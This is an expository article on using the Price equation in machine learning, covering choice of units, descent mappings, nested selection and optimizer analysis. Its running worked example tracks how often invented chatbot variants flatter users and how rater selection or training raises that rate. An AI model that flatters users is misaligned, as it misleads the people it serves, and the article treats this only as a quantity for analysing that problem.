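# Choosing units and parent-offspring mappings when the Price equation is applied to machine learning

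## What the Price equation needs before it can be applied

The Price equation is a formula from evolutionary biology that splits the change in a population's average into two parts. One part arises because some members of the population leave more descendants than others, and the other arises because descendants differ from their parents. Nothing in the formula is specific to living things. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, lists uses in epidemiology, ecology and cosmology. More recently, *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies it to learning algorithms, and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) applies it to AI systems that design their own successors.

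Suppose a company runs ten chatbots, and their mean score on a mathematics test rises from 60 to 70. The company may have withdrawn the weak chatbots and left the rest unchanged, kept and improved all ten, or done some of both. The Price equation can distinguish these cases, which the two means alone cannot, but only after someone has specified what counts as a member of the population and which later member descends from which earlier one. Biologists can often determine both by looking at the organisms. In machine learning, the members could be anything from single answers to whole products, and the same change can be entirely due to selection under one choice and involve no selection under another.

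### From the definition of a mean to the equation

The Price equation starts with a population of units whose average trait we want to track. Unit $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the population and has trait $z_i$, a measured quantity such as a test score. The shares add up to 1, so the population mean is $\bar z = \sum q_i z_i$. A descendant mapping assigns every member of a later population to a unit in the first. A share $q_i'$ of the later population descends from unit $i$, and the average trait of those descendants is $z_i' = z_i + \Delta z_i$. The fitness of unit $i$ is the factor by which its share changes, $w_i = q_i'/q_i$. Since the later shares also add up to 1, mean fitness is 1.

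The rest is rearrangement, and it follows Gardner's derivation. Writing $E$ for the average over the first population, the mean of the later population is

$$\bar z' = \sum w_i q_i (z_i + \Delta z_i) = E(wz) + E(w\,\Delta z)$$

Subtracting the first population's mean gives the change:

$$\Delta\bar z = \big[E(wz) - \bar z\big] + E(w\,\Delta z)$$

The covariance of $w$ and $z$ is by definition $E(wz) - E(w)E(z)$, and because $E(w) = 1$, the square bracket is exactly that covariance. So

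$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + E(w\,\Delta z)$$

The first term is the selection term and the second the transmission term.

To calculate the covariance between fitness and a trait, each unit's deviation from mean fitness is multiplied by its deviation from the mean trait value, and these products are averaged over all units. The covariance is positive if units with high trait values tend to leave more descendants, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if all units have the same fitness, however much their trait values differ. The transmission term is the average change in trait value between each unit and its descendants, weighted by the unit's fitness, so units without descendants contribute nothing.

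The derivation assumes nothing about how the world works. Gardner therefore calls the equation an identity and says that it does not predict change. Critics are harsher, and liken it to the footballer's advice to score more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that the equation is useful as a definition of selection. The equation balances for any consistent set of inputs, so checking that it balances will not reveal a poor choice of units.

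### Price's general notion of selection

Price (1970) introduced the covariance formula in a short note in *Nature*, as a first report on a general mathematics of selection. In its main case, which is genetic, the change in a gene's frequency from one generation to the next equals the covariance between an individual's number of offspring and the gene's frequency in that individual, divided by the mean number of offspring. (The division is unnecessary if fitness is scaled to a mean of 1.) A longer version of the formula adds a second term, which Price expected to be zero, apart from chance, when the gene is passed on at random. The note also gives an example without genes. If a student's chance of passing a course depends on IQ, the covariance gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter and those who finish. If the course also changes their IQs, the longer version applies.

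In a 1972 paper, Price extended the mathematics to cover every kind of evolutionary change. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, quotes Price's remark in that paper that he meant the formula mainly for deriving general relations and clarifying ideas, "rather than for numerical calculation".

*The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995), written around 1971 and published after Price's death, contains his clearest account of what he meant by selection. He wanted a definition that left out preference and decision, so that it would cover both a river sorting stones and a buyer sorting eggs. His definition uses two sets, in which each member of the first has one counterpart in the second, a "package" that may hold many things or none. Selection has taken place if the amounts in the packages are non-randomly related to the trait values of the originals. A package may contain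 the same material as the original, a copy of it, something derived from it, or something with "some other special close relation" to it. This relation can be loose enough that Price was willing to count the pictures at an 1874 exhibition as the first set and the music Mussorgsky wrote about them as the second, with bars of music as the amount.

### Six apples

Price's simplest example is a set of twelve apples from which someone takes seven. In *The Price Equation Since Price*, Mann (2025) turns this into a shopper at a grocer's and adds damage from handling. To keep the sums short, suppose there are only six apples, with qualities 1 to 6. If the shopper takes the best three, mean quality goes from 3.5 in the shop to 5 in the basket.

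| Quality in the shop ($z$) | Share of the shop | Share of the basket | Fitness ($w$) | Quality after bruising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2 | 5.5 |

Each apple is its own descendant. If no apple bruises, $E(wz)$ is 2 × (4 + 5 + 6) / 6 = 5, and the selection term is 5 − 3.5 = +1.5. The transmission term is zero, so selection accounts for the whole rise. If each chosen apple loses 0.5 to bruises on the way home, the selection term is still +1.5, but the transmission term is 2 × 3 × (−0.5) / 6 = −0.5. The basket's mean is then 4.5, one point above the shop's.

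### What has to be fixed beforehand

The apples made the choices look automatic. There are five of them, and changing any one can change the result.

The analyst first has to choose the units and the boundary of the population they belong to. If the analyst treats the shop's whole stock as one unit and the basket as its descendant, there is only one fitness value, 1. The selection term is then zero, and the entire rise of 1.5 (without bruising) moves into the transmission term, even though the shopper did the same thing in both accounts.

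The Price equation also needs a mapping from descendants to ancestors. Suppose a clerk mistakenly records the basket's apples of quality 4, 5 and 6 as the descendants of the shop's apples of quality 1, 2 and 3. The selection term becomes −1.5 and the transmission term becomes +3, but their sum is still +1.5. Frank points out that the mathematics allows any assignment of descendants to ancestors. Mann warns against the subtler mistake of grouping members of the later population by their own traits instead of their ancestry. If a parent 160 cm tall has a child who grows to 170 cm, the child belongs in the 160 cm parent's group. Likewise, if further training makes a weak model as good as a strong one, the improved model is still a descendant of the weak one.

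The analyst must also choose the shares $q_i$, which many authors call weights. Equal shares are usual, but Price noted that apples can be measured by mass as well as by number. If the apple of quality 6 is twice as heavy as each of the others, the mean by mass goes from 3.86 to 5.25, so the selection term is about 1.39 instead of 1.5. For AI products, the analyst must similarly decide whether a chatbot with a million users counts for more than one with a thousand.

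The trait has to be a number, and the choice of numbers can change the result. Mann imagines a child who picks all the red balls from a bin with equal numbers of red, green and blue. If red is coded as 0, green as 1 and blue as 2, the average falls. If the code is reversed, the average rises, and if red is given the middle value, the average stays the same. The usual solution is to ask a yes-or-no question and score yes as 1 and no as 0, so that the average is a proportion. The share of a model's answers that flatter the user is a trait of this kind.

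Finally, the equation needs a time interval. Suppose the shopper squeezes all six apples before choosing, so that each loses 0.5 in the shop. Measured from before the squeezing, the change is +1.5 from selection and −0.5 from transmission. Measured from just after it, the mean rises from 3 to 4.5, all from selection.

*Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) gives an explicit rule for counting descendants. Every agent receives an identity number at a first date, and its descendants are counted at a second date. A descendant is anyone who inherited the ancestor's traits, by birth or by imitation, and an agent alive at both dates counts as one of its own descendants. Fitness in that study therefore combines survival, reproduction and being copied. A rule that counted only births would have given different fitnesses for the same history.

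The classical form of the equation also requires the mapping to assign every member of the later population to "one and only one parent", as Gardner's derivation does. A parent may have many offspring or none. But an offspring with two parents would be counted twice, so the shares of the later population would add up to more than 1, and an offspring with no parent would not be counted at all.

Sexual reproduction seems to break this rule, so Price changed the unit of descent. He assigned each successful egg or sperm cell to the one bird that produced it, rather than assigning each chick to two parents. In his worked example, six birds have 12 positions for a gene, and the variant of interest occupies 7 of them. Their successful sex cells have 18 positions, 9 with the variant, so its frequency falls from 0.58 to 0.50 through selection among parents. The cells pair into chicks in a separate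 step, which he called redistribution and which doesn't change the gene counts. This method works because genes come in countable pieces with one source each. Where no such pieces exist, other versions of the equation are available. Frank allows a descendant to be divided among its ancestors, and *GENERALIZATION OF THE PRICE EQUATION FOR EVOLUTIONARY CHANGE* (Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, 2009) permits any pattern of links between ancestors and descendants.

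### The candidates in machine learning

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing nodes joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight, and training a model means adjusting its weights. (These are unrelated to the population weights above.) A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's weights at one moment in training, so a single training run can produce many checkpoints. A prompt is the text that someone gives the model to respond to, and a sampled output is one response drawn from the model for a given prompt. The same model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

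Developers make new models from old ones in several ways, and each suggests a different parent-offspring mapping. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, usually for a narrower purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of training a general model on a large collection of radiological images. The natural parent is the model before fine-tuning. The same report describes distillation as training a "student" model on the outputs of a usually larger "teacher". If the student was already a trained model, its starting weights came from one source and much of its new behaviour from another, and the one-parent rule requires choosing between them. Merging, as *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, combines the weights of several trained networks into a single model, which therefore has several parents.

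A deployed product is different from a model. The safety report distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Developers keep updating such systems after release, so a product can keep its name and users while the models inside it change.

### Why the split matters

Selecting on one quality also shifts any other quality correlated with it. Price's example was a prospector who picks ore samples by their visible gold. If silver tends to occur in the same rock, the silver content of the collection rises too, even though the prospector never looked for silver and might not recognise it.

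The same can happen with a flawed measure of quality in AI. In an invented batch of 100 sampled outputs, 20 flatter the user. Human raters keep the 50 they like best, and because flattery pleases them a little, they keep 15 of the 20 flattering answers and 35 of the other 80. The proportion of flattery rises from 20 to 30 per cent. Flattering answers have a relative fitness of 1.5 and the others 0.875, so the selection term is +0.10. The transmission term is zero because no answer changed. The batch became more flattering even though none of its answers adapted to the raters, and finished text cannot try to game a rating.

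Suppose instead that the company keeps all 100 answers and runs them through an editing program, which turns 10 of the plain ones into flattering ones. The proportion of flattering answers again rises from 20 to 30 per cent, but the selection term is now zero and the transmission term is +0.10. Philosophers and biologists dispute whether the two terms should be called causes. Even if the terms are only bookkeeping, the company can use them to decide what to fix. In the first case it should look at how its raters judge answers, and in the second at what its editing program does to the text.

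## One model update divided up under different units

A single update can combine selection with change inside the units. A company might run one chatbot on two variants of a model, A and B, and send half of the users' questions to each. Variant A flatters the user in 10 per cent of its answers and B in 30 per cent, so 20 per cent of all answers are flattering. The company then trains both variants further, and their rates rise to 20 and 40 per cent. It also raises B's share of the questions to three quarters. The overall rate is now 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.35.

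Both variants run under two system prompts, which are standing instructions the company places ahead of each user's message. One is to give brief answers and the other is to give friendly ones. Half of each variant's traffic runs under each prompt, both before and after the update.

The flattery rate has risen by 0.15, and no choice of units below changes that total. The split between selection and transmission depends on the units and on their parentage:

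| Units | Parentage | Fitness | Selection | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variants A and B | Each from its earlier self | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| The whole product | From its earlier self | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Flattering and plain answers | Each type from the same type | 1.75 and 0.8125 | 0.15 | 0 |
| The two system prompts | Each from its earlier self | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Variants A and B | New A and new B both from old B | 0 and 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
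| Variants A and B | New A half from each, new B from old B | 0.25 and 1.75 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

### The same events under four kinds of unit

When the variants are the units, A's share of the traffic halves and B's grows by half, so their fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5. The selection term is 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.30) − 0.20 = 0.05. The flattery rate would have risen by this much if the company had moved the traffic and done no further training. The transmission term is 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.10) = 0.10.

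The fitness weights make no difference to the transmission term here, because training changed both variants by the same amount. If training had raised only B's rate, by 0.20, the simple average of the two changes would still be 0.10, but the transmission term would be 0.15, because B answers most of the questions by the end.

If the whole product is the unit, the entire rise goes into the transmission term, as it did when the shop's whole stock was one unit. An outside auditor who has only the product's average flattery rate, and not the traffic logs, cannot divide the change further.

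The result reverses when the units are types of answer. Flattering answers go from 20 to 35 per cent, which gives them a fitness of 0.35/0.20 = 1.75. Plain answers go from 80 to 65 per cent, which gives them a fitness of 0.8125. The trait is 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for a plain one, so the selection term is 1.75 × 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.15 and the transmission term is zero.

That zero is suspect because it would appear whatever the company had done. The analyst has assumed that each answer descends from an answer of the same type, flattering or plain, so no descendant can differ from its parent. This is the sorting by later traits that Mann warns against, unless some process copies or reinforces each type of answer, and it is disputed whether training does so.

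A different mapping gives the opposite split, even though the units are still answers. The company might ask the chatbot a fixed list of questions before and after the update and find the same rise in the overall flattery rate, from 20 to 35 per cent. An analyst could then treat each new answer as the descendant of the old answer to the same question. Every old answer has one descendant, so every fitness is 1 and the whole 0.15 increase is transmission.

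Using system prompts as the units can hide selection. Each prompt handles half of the traffic before and after the update, so both have a fitness of 1 and the selection term is zero, however much the prompts differ in flattery. If the brief prompt's flattery rate starts at 15 per cent and the friendly one's at 25, they could end at 30 and 40. Both prompts then seem to have become worse by 15 points, although nobody edited either one. Part of the increase occurred because the company moved traffic from A to B under each prompt.

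All of these calculations weight each variant by its traffic. If the company counted variants instead of answers, A and B would have one successor each and there would be no selection. The average over variants would rise from 0.20 to 0.30, so the total change to be explained would be 0.10 instead of 0.15. Biologists face a similar choice when they measure the success of a group. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, notes that some count the new individuals a group produces and others count the new groups, and that the two counts disagree when groups vary in size.

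### Changing only the parentage

In this case, the variants are still the units, and the traffic and flattery rates are the same, but the company discarded the old A instead of training it further. It then made the new A by distilling a fresh network from B. Both new variants therefore descend from the old B, which has a fitness of 2, while the old A has a fitness of 0. B's flattery rate was 0.30, and the average among its descendants is 0.35. The selection term is therefore 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, and the transmission term is 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05.

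The new A flatters in 20 per cent of its answers, whether it was made from the old A or from B. That is 10 percentage points more than the old A and 10 points less than B. The company could therefore describe the same checkpoint as worse or better than its parent, depending on which model it was made from.

If half of the new A's parentage is assigned to each old variant, the old A accounts for 0.125 of the later traffic and the old B for 0.875. Their fitnesses are 0.25 and 1.75, and the selection and transmission terms are both 0.075. This case needs one of the extended versions of the equation. Each further tenth of the new A's parentage that the analyst assigns to the old B moves 0.005 from the transmission term to the selection term.

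Traffic shares and flattery rates are not enough to distinguish these histories. *Natural selection at multiple scales* (Frank, 2024) illustrates the same problem with a hypothetical fossil record of horses, in which two different histories produce the same rise in body size across samples from three successive dates. In one, size increases within most species. In the other, size tends to fall within each species, but the largest species outlasts the rest, and its success outweighs the decline. To decide between them, a palaeontologist has to know which later horses descend from which earlier ones. A company can usually look up the descent of its models in its training records, if it has kept them.

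### The nested Price equation

When the variants are the units, the transmission term of 0.10 combines everything that happened inside them. But a variant's flattery rate is an average over its answers, so an analyst can apply the Price equation again inside each variant.

Call the larger units groups. Group $j$ has mean trait $Z_j$ and fitness $W_j$, and the ordinary Price equation for groups is

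$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(W_j, Z_j) + E(W_j\,\Delta Z_j)$$

Member $i$ of group $j$ has trait $z_{ij}$ and fitness $w_{ij}$, measured against the whole population. The average of $w_{ij}$ inside the group is $W_j$. Dividing by $W_j$ therefore gives each member's fitness relative to its own group, with a mean of 1. The change in the group's average is then

$$\Delta Z_j = \mathrm{Cov}_j\!\left(\frac{w_{ij}}{W_j}, z_{ij}\right) + E_j\!\left(\frac{w_{ij}}{W_j}\,\Delta z_{ij}\right)$$

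where the subscript $j$ on $\mathrm{Cov}$ and $E$ means that they cover only the members of group $j$. Multiplying both sides by $W_j$ removes the division:

$$W_j\,\Delta Z_j = \mathrm{Cov}_j(w_{ij}, z_{ij}) + E_j(w_{ij}\,\Delta z_{ij})$$

The left side is the quantity inside the last term of the group equation. Substituting gives the nested, or multilevel, form:

$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(W_j, Z_j) + E\big[\mathrm{Cov}_j(w_{ij}, z_{ij})\big] + E\big[E_j(w_{ij}\,\Delta z_{ij})\big]$$

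The three terms are selection between groups, selection within groups, and change between the members and their descendants. (A group with no descendants has $W_j = 0$, so the division is undefined, but it adds nothing to the last two terms.) The only condition is that a group's descendants are the descendants of its members.

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* takes the same approach and calls the result a tautologically true expansion. An analyst can repeat the step for any number of levels. Gardner derives the two selection terms from the law of total covariance, under which the covariance across a whole population equals the covariance between group averages plus the average covariance within groups.

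For the chatbot, the groups are the variants and the members are their flattering and plain answers:

| Answers | Share before | Share after | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering, from A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Plain, from A | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Flattering, from B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| Plain, from B | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.29 |

Selection between the variants is still 0.05. The proportion of flattering answers rises by 0.10 within each variant. Multiplying this rise by fitness gives 0.05 for A, whose fitness is 0.5, and 0.15 for B, whose fitness is 1.5. Selection within variants is the average of these two values, 0.10. The last term is zero because each type of answer again descends from its own type.

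So the 0.10 that counted as transmission between old and new variants is selection among answers, one level down. The selection term for answer types, 0.15, is the sum of selection at the two levels, 0.05 + 0.10. The arithmetic would be the same even if training did not work by sorting answers.

The same relation between levels occurs in living cells. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, describes yeast in which some mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing parts, carry shortened genomes. The short genomes replicate faster than the full ones and can spread inside a cell, even though they reduce the cell's success. This spread is selection when the units are genomes, but part of transmission when the units are cells, because it makes offspring cells differ from their parents.

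Frank adds that the more rounds of selection take place within groups for every round between them, the more the change within groups dominates. The chatbot company might make thousands of small training adjustments between two decisions about traffic, and the change within variants includes the effects of all of them.

The nested form does not help anyone choose the groups. Frank points out that the mathematics works for almost any grouping, including groups whose members never interact, and that most possible groupings have no biological meaning. For example, the company could group its answers by the first letter of the user's name, and the three terms would still add up to 0.15.

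### Incomes in Chicago

Selection can also have opposite signs at different levels, as data on American neighbourhoods show. In *Spatial Selection and the Multiscale Dynamics of Urban Change*, Kemp, Fürsich and colleagues (2025) applied the nested equation to incomes in the Chicago metropolitan area between 2014 and 2019. Their smallest units were census block groups of about 1,000 people, which nest inside tracts, communities, counties and the whole area. The trait was the logarithm of income, and a place's fitness was its population growth relative to the larger unit around it. Selection is positive when population shifts towards richer places.

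In the near north and northwest of the city, population shifted towards richer tracts, but towards poorer block groups within those tracts. Kemp and colleagues suggest that residents may want the amenities of a good tract but can afford only its cheaper blocks. Whether an analyst finds positive or negative selection on income there depends on whether they compare tracts or the block groups within them.

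Selection within tracts was positive in some and negative in others, so much of it cancels out in the total. Ignoring signs, selection within a tract averaged 13.6 per cent of the area's income growth. In aggregate, selection within tracts contributed −1.4 per cent of growth, and selection across communities contributed 3.3 per cent. A small selection term for a whole city can therefore hide strong sorting between neighbouring streets.

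The lowest level has the same limitation as the chatbot treated as one product. Kemp and colleagues give pay rises, job losses and retirements as examples of what belongs in the transmission term. But their units are places, so if a rich household replaces a poor one in the same block group, the resulting rise in the block group's average income also counts as transmission. If households were the units, part of that change could count as selection.

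### Comparing ways of dividing Wikipedia articles

The units in the Chicago example came from the census. Hilbert, Oh and Monge (2016), in *Evolution of what?*, instead compared almost 1,000 multilevel partitions of eight networked populations by how much selection each revealed. They found stronger selection when they grouped members by network position than by the members' own traits.

Ren and He (2023), in *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems*, doubted that this would hold for shared knowledge, where content might matter more than connections. They noted that about three quarters of the earlier study's pairwise comparisons were statistically insignificant, and that its network of YouTube videos was an exception to the general result. For their own test, they started with 910 Wikipedia articles on aquarium fish and removed those that lacked a valid quality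 rating or were created after the start of 2017. They followed the remaining 394 for 163 weeks, which gave 162 week-to-week changes.

Ren and He divided the articles in 21 ways. Eleven used content, such as an article's length, number of references or readability. The other ten used the network that links two articles when the same person has edited both. For each measure, they split the articles into a high group and a low group at the mean. They based fitness on page views.

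They did not calculate the covariance between fitness and article length, or any other of the 21 traits. Their formula was

$$\Delta\bar w = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w}$$

If fitness itself is the trait and the transmission term is zero, the Price equation gives the change in mean fitness as the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. The variance appears because it is the covariance of fitness with itself, and the division is needed because $w$ is not scaled to a mean of 1. Article length is then used only to sort articles into groups.

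The variance in fitness can rank units differently from the selection term for a trait. In the chatbot example, the variance is 0.25 between the variants and about 0.14 between the answer types, but the selection term for flattery is three times as large for the answer types. The rankings can differ because the variance measures how unequally the groups grew, while the selection term measures how much that growth changed the flattery rate.

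The variance also depends on the sizes of the groups. For two groups with shares $p$ and $1-p$, it is $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference in fitness, so the same difference produces almost three times as much variance in an even split as in a split of 10 to 90. Splitting at the mean can produce uneven groups, so some of the differences between the 21 measures could come from group size alone.

Ren and He converted their selection values to percentile ranks, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. The content divisions had an average rank of 0.504 and the network divisions 0.495. About 24 per cent of 10,000 random simulations produced a difference at least as extreme, so they found no evidence that either kind of division reveals more selection. Ranks show which divisions tend to score higher, but not by how much.

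Among the network measures, the average rank was 0.52 for connectivity (how densely an article's neighbours are linked), 0.49 for embeddedness (how central the article is) and 0.48 for redundancy (how much its connections overlap). Ren and He concluded that connectivity differs from the other two, but only the difference from redundancy passes the Bonferroni-Holm correction they used for multiple comparisons, at the usual 5 per cent level. The correction requires the smallest of three p-values to be below about 0.017 and the next below 0.025. Their p-values were 0.015 against redundancy and 0.034 against embeddedness.

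Ren and He left out transmission on the grounds that digital copying is highly accurate. But accurate copying of a text does not keep its page views, which their formula tracks, constant, or stop editors from changing the text. Their result therefore compares how unequally groups of articles grew, without dividing the total change into selection and transmission.

Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022), in *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, estimated both terms for 14,859 Minecraft servers, each with its own community and rules. They found strong selection in favour of rules that give administrators more control, but the changes measured by the second term lowered the average frequency of those same rules. An analysis of selection alone would have missed this decrease. Zhong and colleagues call the second term stochastic, but some of it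 may be deliberate, since an administrator who removes a rule from a surviving server also contributes to it.

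## The view that any consistent choice of units is allowed

All six accounts of the chatbot update add up to 0.15, so there is no arithmetical reason to prefer one. Some theorists see no problem with this, because they treat the Price equation as exact bookkeeping. In their view, any units and mapping that meet the equation's conditions give a true account, and the analyst chooses among these accounts according to the question being asked.

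A manager deciding whether to withdraw variant B needs to know how much of the rise came from moving traffic to it, so she must treat the variants as units. A regulator who wants to know how much flattery users meet can treat the whole product as one unit. The manager finds a selection term of 0.05 and the regulator finds zero, but these results are compatible because she is measuring selection among variants and he is measuring selection among products. They would contradict each other only if both reported "selection" without naming the units.

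### Gardner's two assemblages

Gardner describes the Price equation as a statement about two assemblages joined by a mapping. He calls their members parents and offspring, but the assemblages can be in different places instead of at different times. A company could compare its chatbot in two countries on the same day and map each variant in the first to the same variant in the second. If the first country sends half of its questions to B and the second sends three quarters, the flattery rates are 20 and 25 per cent, and the whole difference is a selection term of 0.05, even though nobody has copied, trained or withdrawn anything.

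Gardner lists four things that any claim about selection must specify: the unit, the arena (the set of units under comparison), the character (the trait) and the target (the fitness measure). For the manager, the unit is the variant, the arena is the set of variants that share the product's traffic, the character is the flattery rate, and the target is the growth in a variant's share of that traffic. Gardner also doesn't count a covariance as selection unless one of the variables is a fitness. If users rate flattering variants higher, that correlation becomes selection only if the ratings change how much traffic each variant receives.

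The definition also deliberately leaves out a lot, including any requirement that the units compete. Darwin took from Malthus the idea that organisms struggle over limited resources, and many biologists came to see that struggle as part of what selection is. But Gardner points out that selection also occurs among lineages that all grow without limit, provided they grow at different rates. An analyst can therefore measure selection among chatbots without first deciding whether they compete.

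His main example of the benefits comes from a long dispute in biology over why animals help others when doing so lowers their own fitness. One side explained helping by benefits to relatives (kin selection), and the other by benefits to the group (group selection). An invented case shows how the two explanations can give the same answer. Sixteen animals live in three pairs of helpers, three pairs of non-helpers and two mixed pairs. Helping reduces the helper's relative fitness by 0.2 and raises its partner's by 0.6. From a baseline of 0.8, each animal in a helper pair has a fitness of 1.2, and each animal in a non-helper pair stays at 0.8. In a mixed pair, the helper has 0.6 and its partner 1.4. If offspring behave like their parents, the proportion of helpers rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent.

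In the kin selection account, the individual is still the unit, and the effect of helping on fitness has two parts. The direct effect is −0.2. The indirect effect is the benefit of 0.6 multiplied by relatedness. Relatedness here is the difference between a helper's chance of having a helper as partner (0.75) and a non-helper's chance (0.25), which is 0.5. The sum of the two effects is −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1. Multiplying this by the variance of the trait, 0.25, gives a selection term of 0.025.

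The group selection account uses the nested equation, with pairs as the groups. Selection between pairs is +0.075, because pairs with more helpers do better. Selection within pairs is −0.05, because the helper does worse than its partner in each mixed pair. The total is again 0.025. Gardner concludes that the two sides were describing one process in different ways and that their debate was "largely over nothing". The totals must agree, because both accounts start from the same list of animals and fitnesses. But that does not make the accounts equally good explanations of why the helpers did well.

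### Frank on the value of a notation

Frank concedes more than Gardner does about how little content the equation has. He calls it a set of notational conventions and says that other methods can solve any problem it solves. As far as he knows, he was the first to call it a mathematical tautology, a label that van Veelen and other critics later used against it. Frank does not consider the label a criticism, because much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in different ways. He quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that such conventions are "equally legitimate, though not all are equally convenient", and illustrates the difference in convenience with a hammer, which is good for nails and bad for screws.

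In Frank's view, a good notation can reveal which details don't matter. In the helping example, the result depends on relatedness only through the number 0.5, so populations with very different family structures will have the same selection term if that number, the costs and benefits, and the variance are the same. He thinks the Price equation is useful mainly for revealing such invariances.

The freedom does not end once the units and the mapping are fixed. Frank gives a second way to split the same change:

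$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z') + E(\Delta z)$$

Here the covariance uses the descendants' traits, $z'$, and the second term is a simple average that ignores fitness. In the case where training raised only B's flattery rate, by 0.20, the total rise is also 0.20. The standard equation assigns 0.05 to selection and 0.15 to transmission, while the second version assigns 0.10 to each. The difference of 0.05 is $\mathrm{Cov}(w, \Delta z)$, which is positive because the variant that gained traffic was also the one whose flattery rate rose in training.

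The philosopher Samir Okasha strongly prefers the second version because it keeps fitness out of the transmission term. Frank wants to keep both. He imagines a population in which a few very sick individuals never reproduce, but would pass on a distorted trait if they did. The simple average includes this distortion even though no descendant has it, while the weighted average leaves it out. The two averages differ in the same way when a company spoils an experimental variant in training and then gives it no traffic.

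Frank accepts that bookkeeping has limits. The fitnesses of 0.5 and 1.5 describe one update of the chatbot, and the company cannot use them to calculate the next one unless it assumes that they will stay the same or knows how they will change. An analyst who calculates fitness from the change in traffic also cannot use it to explain that change. If the company sets traffic by a known rule, such as one based on user ratings, the analyst can instead calculate the outcome from the rule. The equation is the same in both cases, and the rule has to come from outside it.

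### From a population of models to force, metric and bias

Frank's *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) uses this freedom to connect selection with the training of neural networks. The units are parameter vectors, each a list of all the weights in one version of a model. Vector $\theta_i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the population, and its parameters are its traits.

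He starts with the ordinary Price equation for the mean vector and rewrites each term. For a single parameter, the slope of the best straight line relating fitness to the parameter is $f = \mathrm{Cov}(w, \theta)/\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$. The selection term is therefore the variance multiplied by the slope. With many parameters, the variance becomes a covariance matrix $\mathbf{M}$, a table of how much each parameter varies and how the parameters vary together, and the slope becomes a list of slopes $\mathbf{f}$, one for each parameter with the others held fixed:

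$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, \boldsymbol\theta) = \mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{f}$$

Frank calls $\mathbf{f}$ the force because it gives the direction in which performance improves. He calls $\mathbf{M}$ the metric because it stretches or shortens movement in each direction. A population cannot move far along a direction in which its members hardly differ, even if performance improves steeply in that direction.

The transmission term becomes the bias. Since mean fitness is 1, $E(w\,\Delta\theta)$ equals $\mathrm{Cov}(w, \Delta\theta) + E(\Delta\theta)$, which Frank writes as

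$$\mathbf{b} = \mathbf{C}\boldsymbol\beta + \boldsymbol\gamma$$

The matrix $\mathbf{C}$ describes how the parameter changes vary, $\boldsymbol\beta$ is the slope of fitness on those changes, and $\boldsymbol\gamma$ is the average change. When training raises only B's flattery rate, the first part is 0.05, the same 0.05 that moves between the two versions of the Price equation, and the second is 0.10. Adding a zero-mean noise term $\boldsymbol\xi$ gives the full law, $\Delta\bar{\boldsymbol\theta} = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol\xi$.

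Most neural networks are trained one vector at a time, so Frank lets the vectors in the population get closer together. As they do, the slope of the fitted line approaches the gradient, which is the slope of performance at a single point. The covariances approach zero, and other quantities replace the covariance matrix. In gradient descent, the simplest training method, the programmer chooses a step size $\eta$ to replace the matrix, and the model moves by $\eta$ times the gradient. In Newton's method, the replacement depends on how sharply the performance surface curves, so the model takes longer steps where the surface curves less.

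Frank then sorts common training methods into the terms of the law. In the table, $g_t$ is the current gradient and $m_{t-1}$ is a running average of earlier gradients, in which a number $u$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the past counts:

| Method | Metric | Force | Bias linked to performance ($\mathbf{C}\boldsymbol\beta$) | Other bias ($\boldsymbol\gamma$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $\eta$ | $g_t$ | 0 | 0 |
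| Gradient descent with a pull towards zero | $\eta$ | $g_t$ | 0 | $-\eta\lambda\theta$ |
| Polyak momentum | $\eta(1-u)$ | $g_t$ | 0 | $\eta u\, m_{t-1}$ |
| Adam | $\eta/(\sqrt{v_t}+c)$ | $g_t$ | metric × $u\,m_{t-1}/(1-u)$ | 0 |

In the second row, $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method pulls every parameter towards zero. Polyak's method adds momentum, so a model keeps moving in the direction of earlier steps. The widely used method Adam also has momentum, but adjusts the step for each parameter separately. It keeps a running average $v_t$ of squared gradients and takes smaller steps where these have been large ($c$ is a small constant). Frank's version of Adam differs from the usual one by a constant factor, which a different step size can offset. When a method estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the data, the sampling error is part of the noise term.

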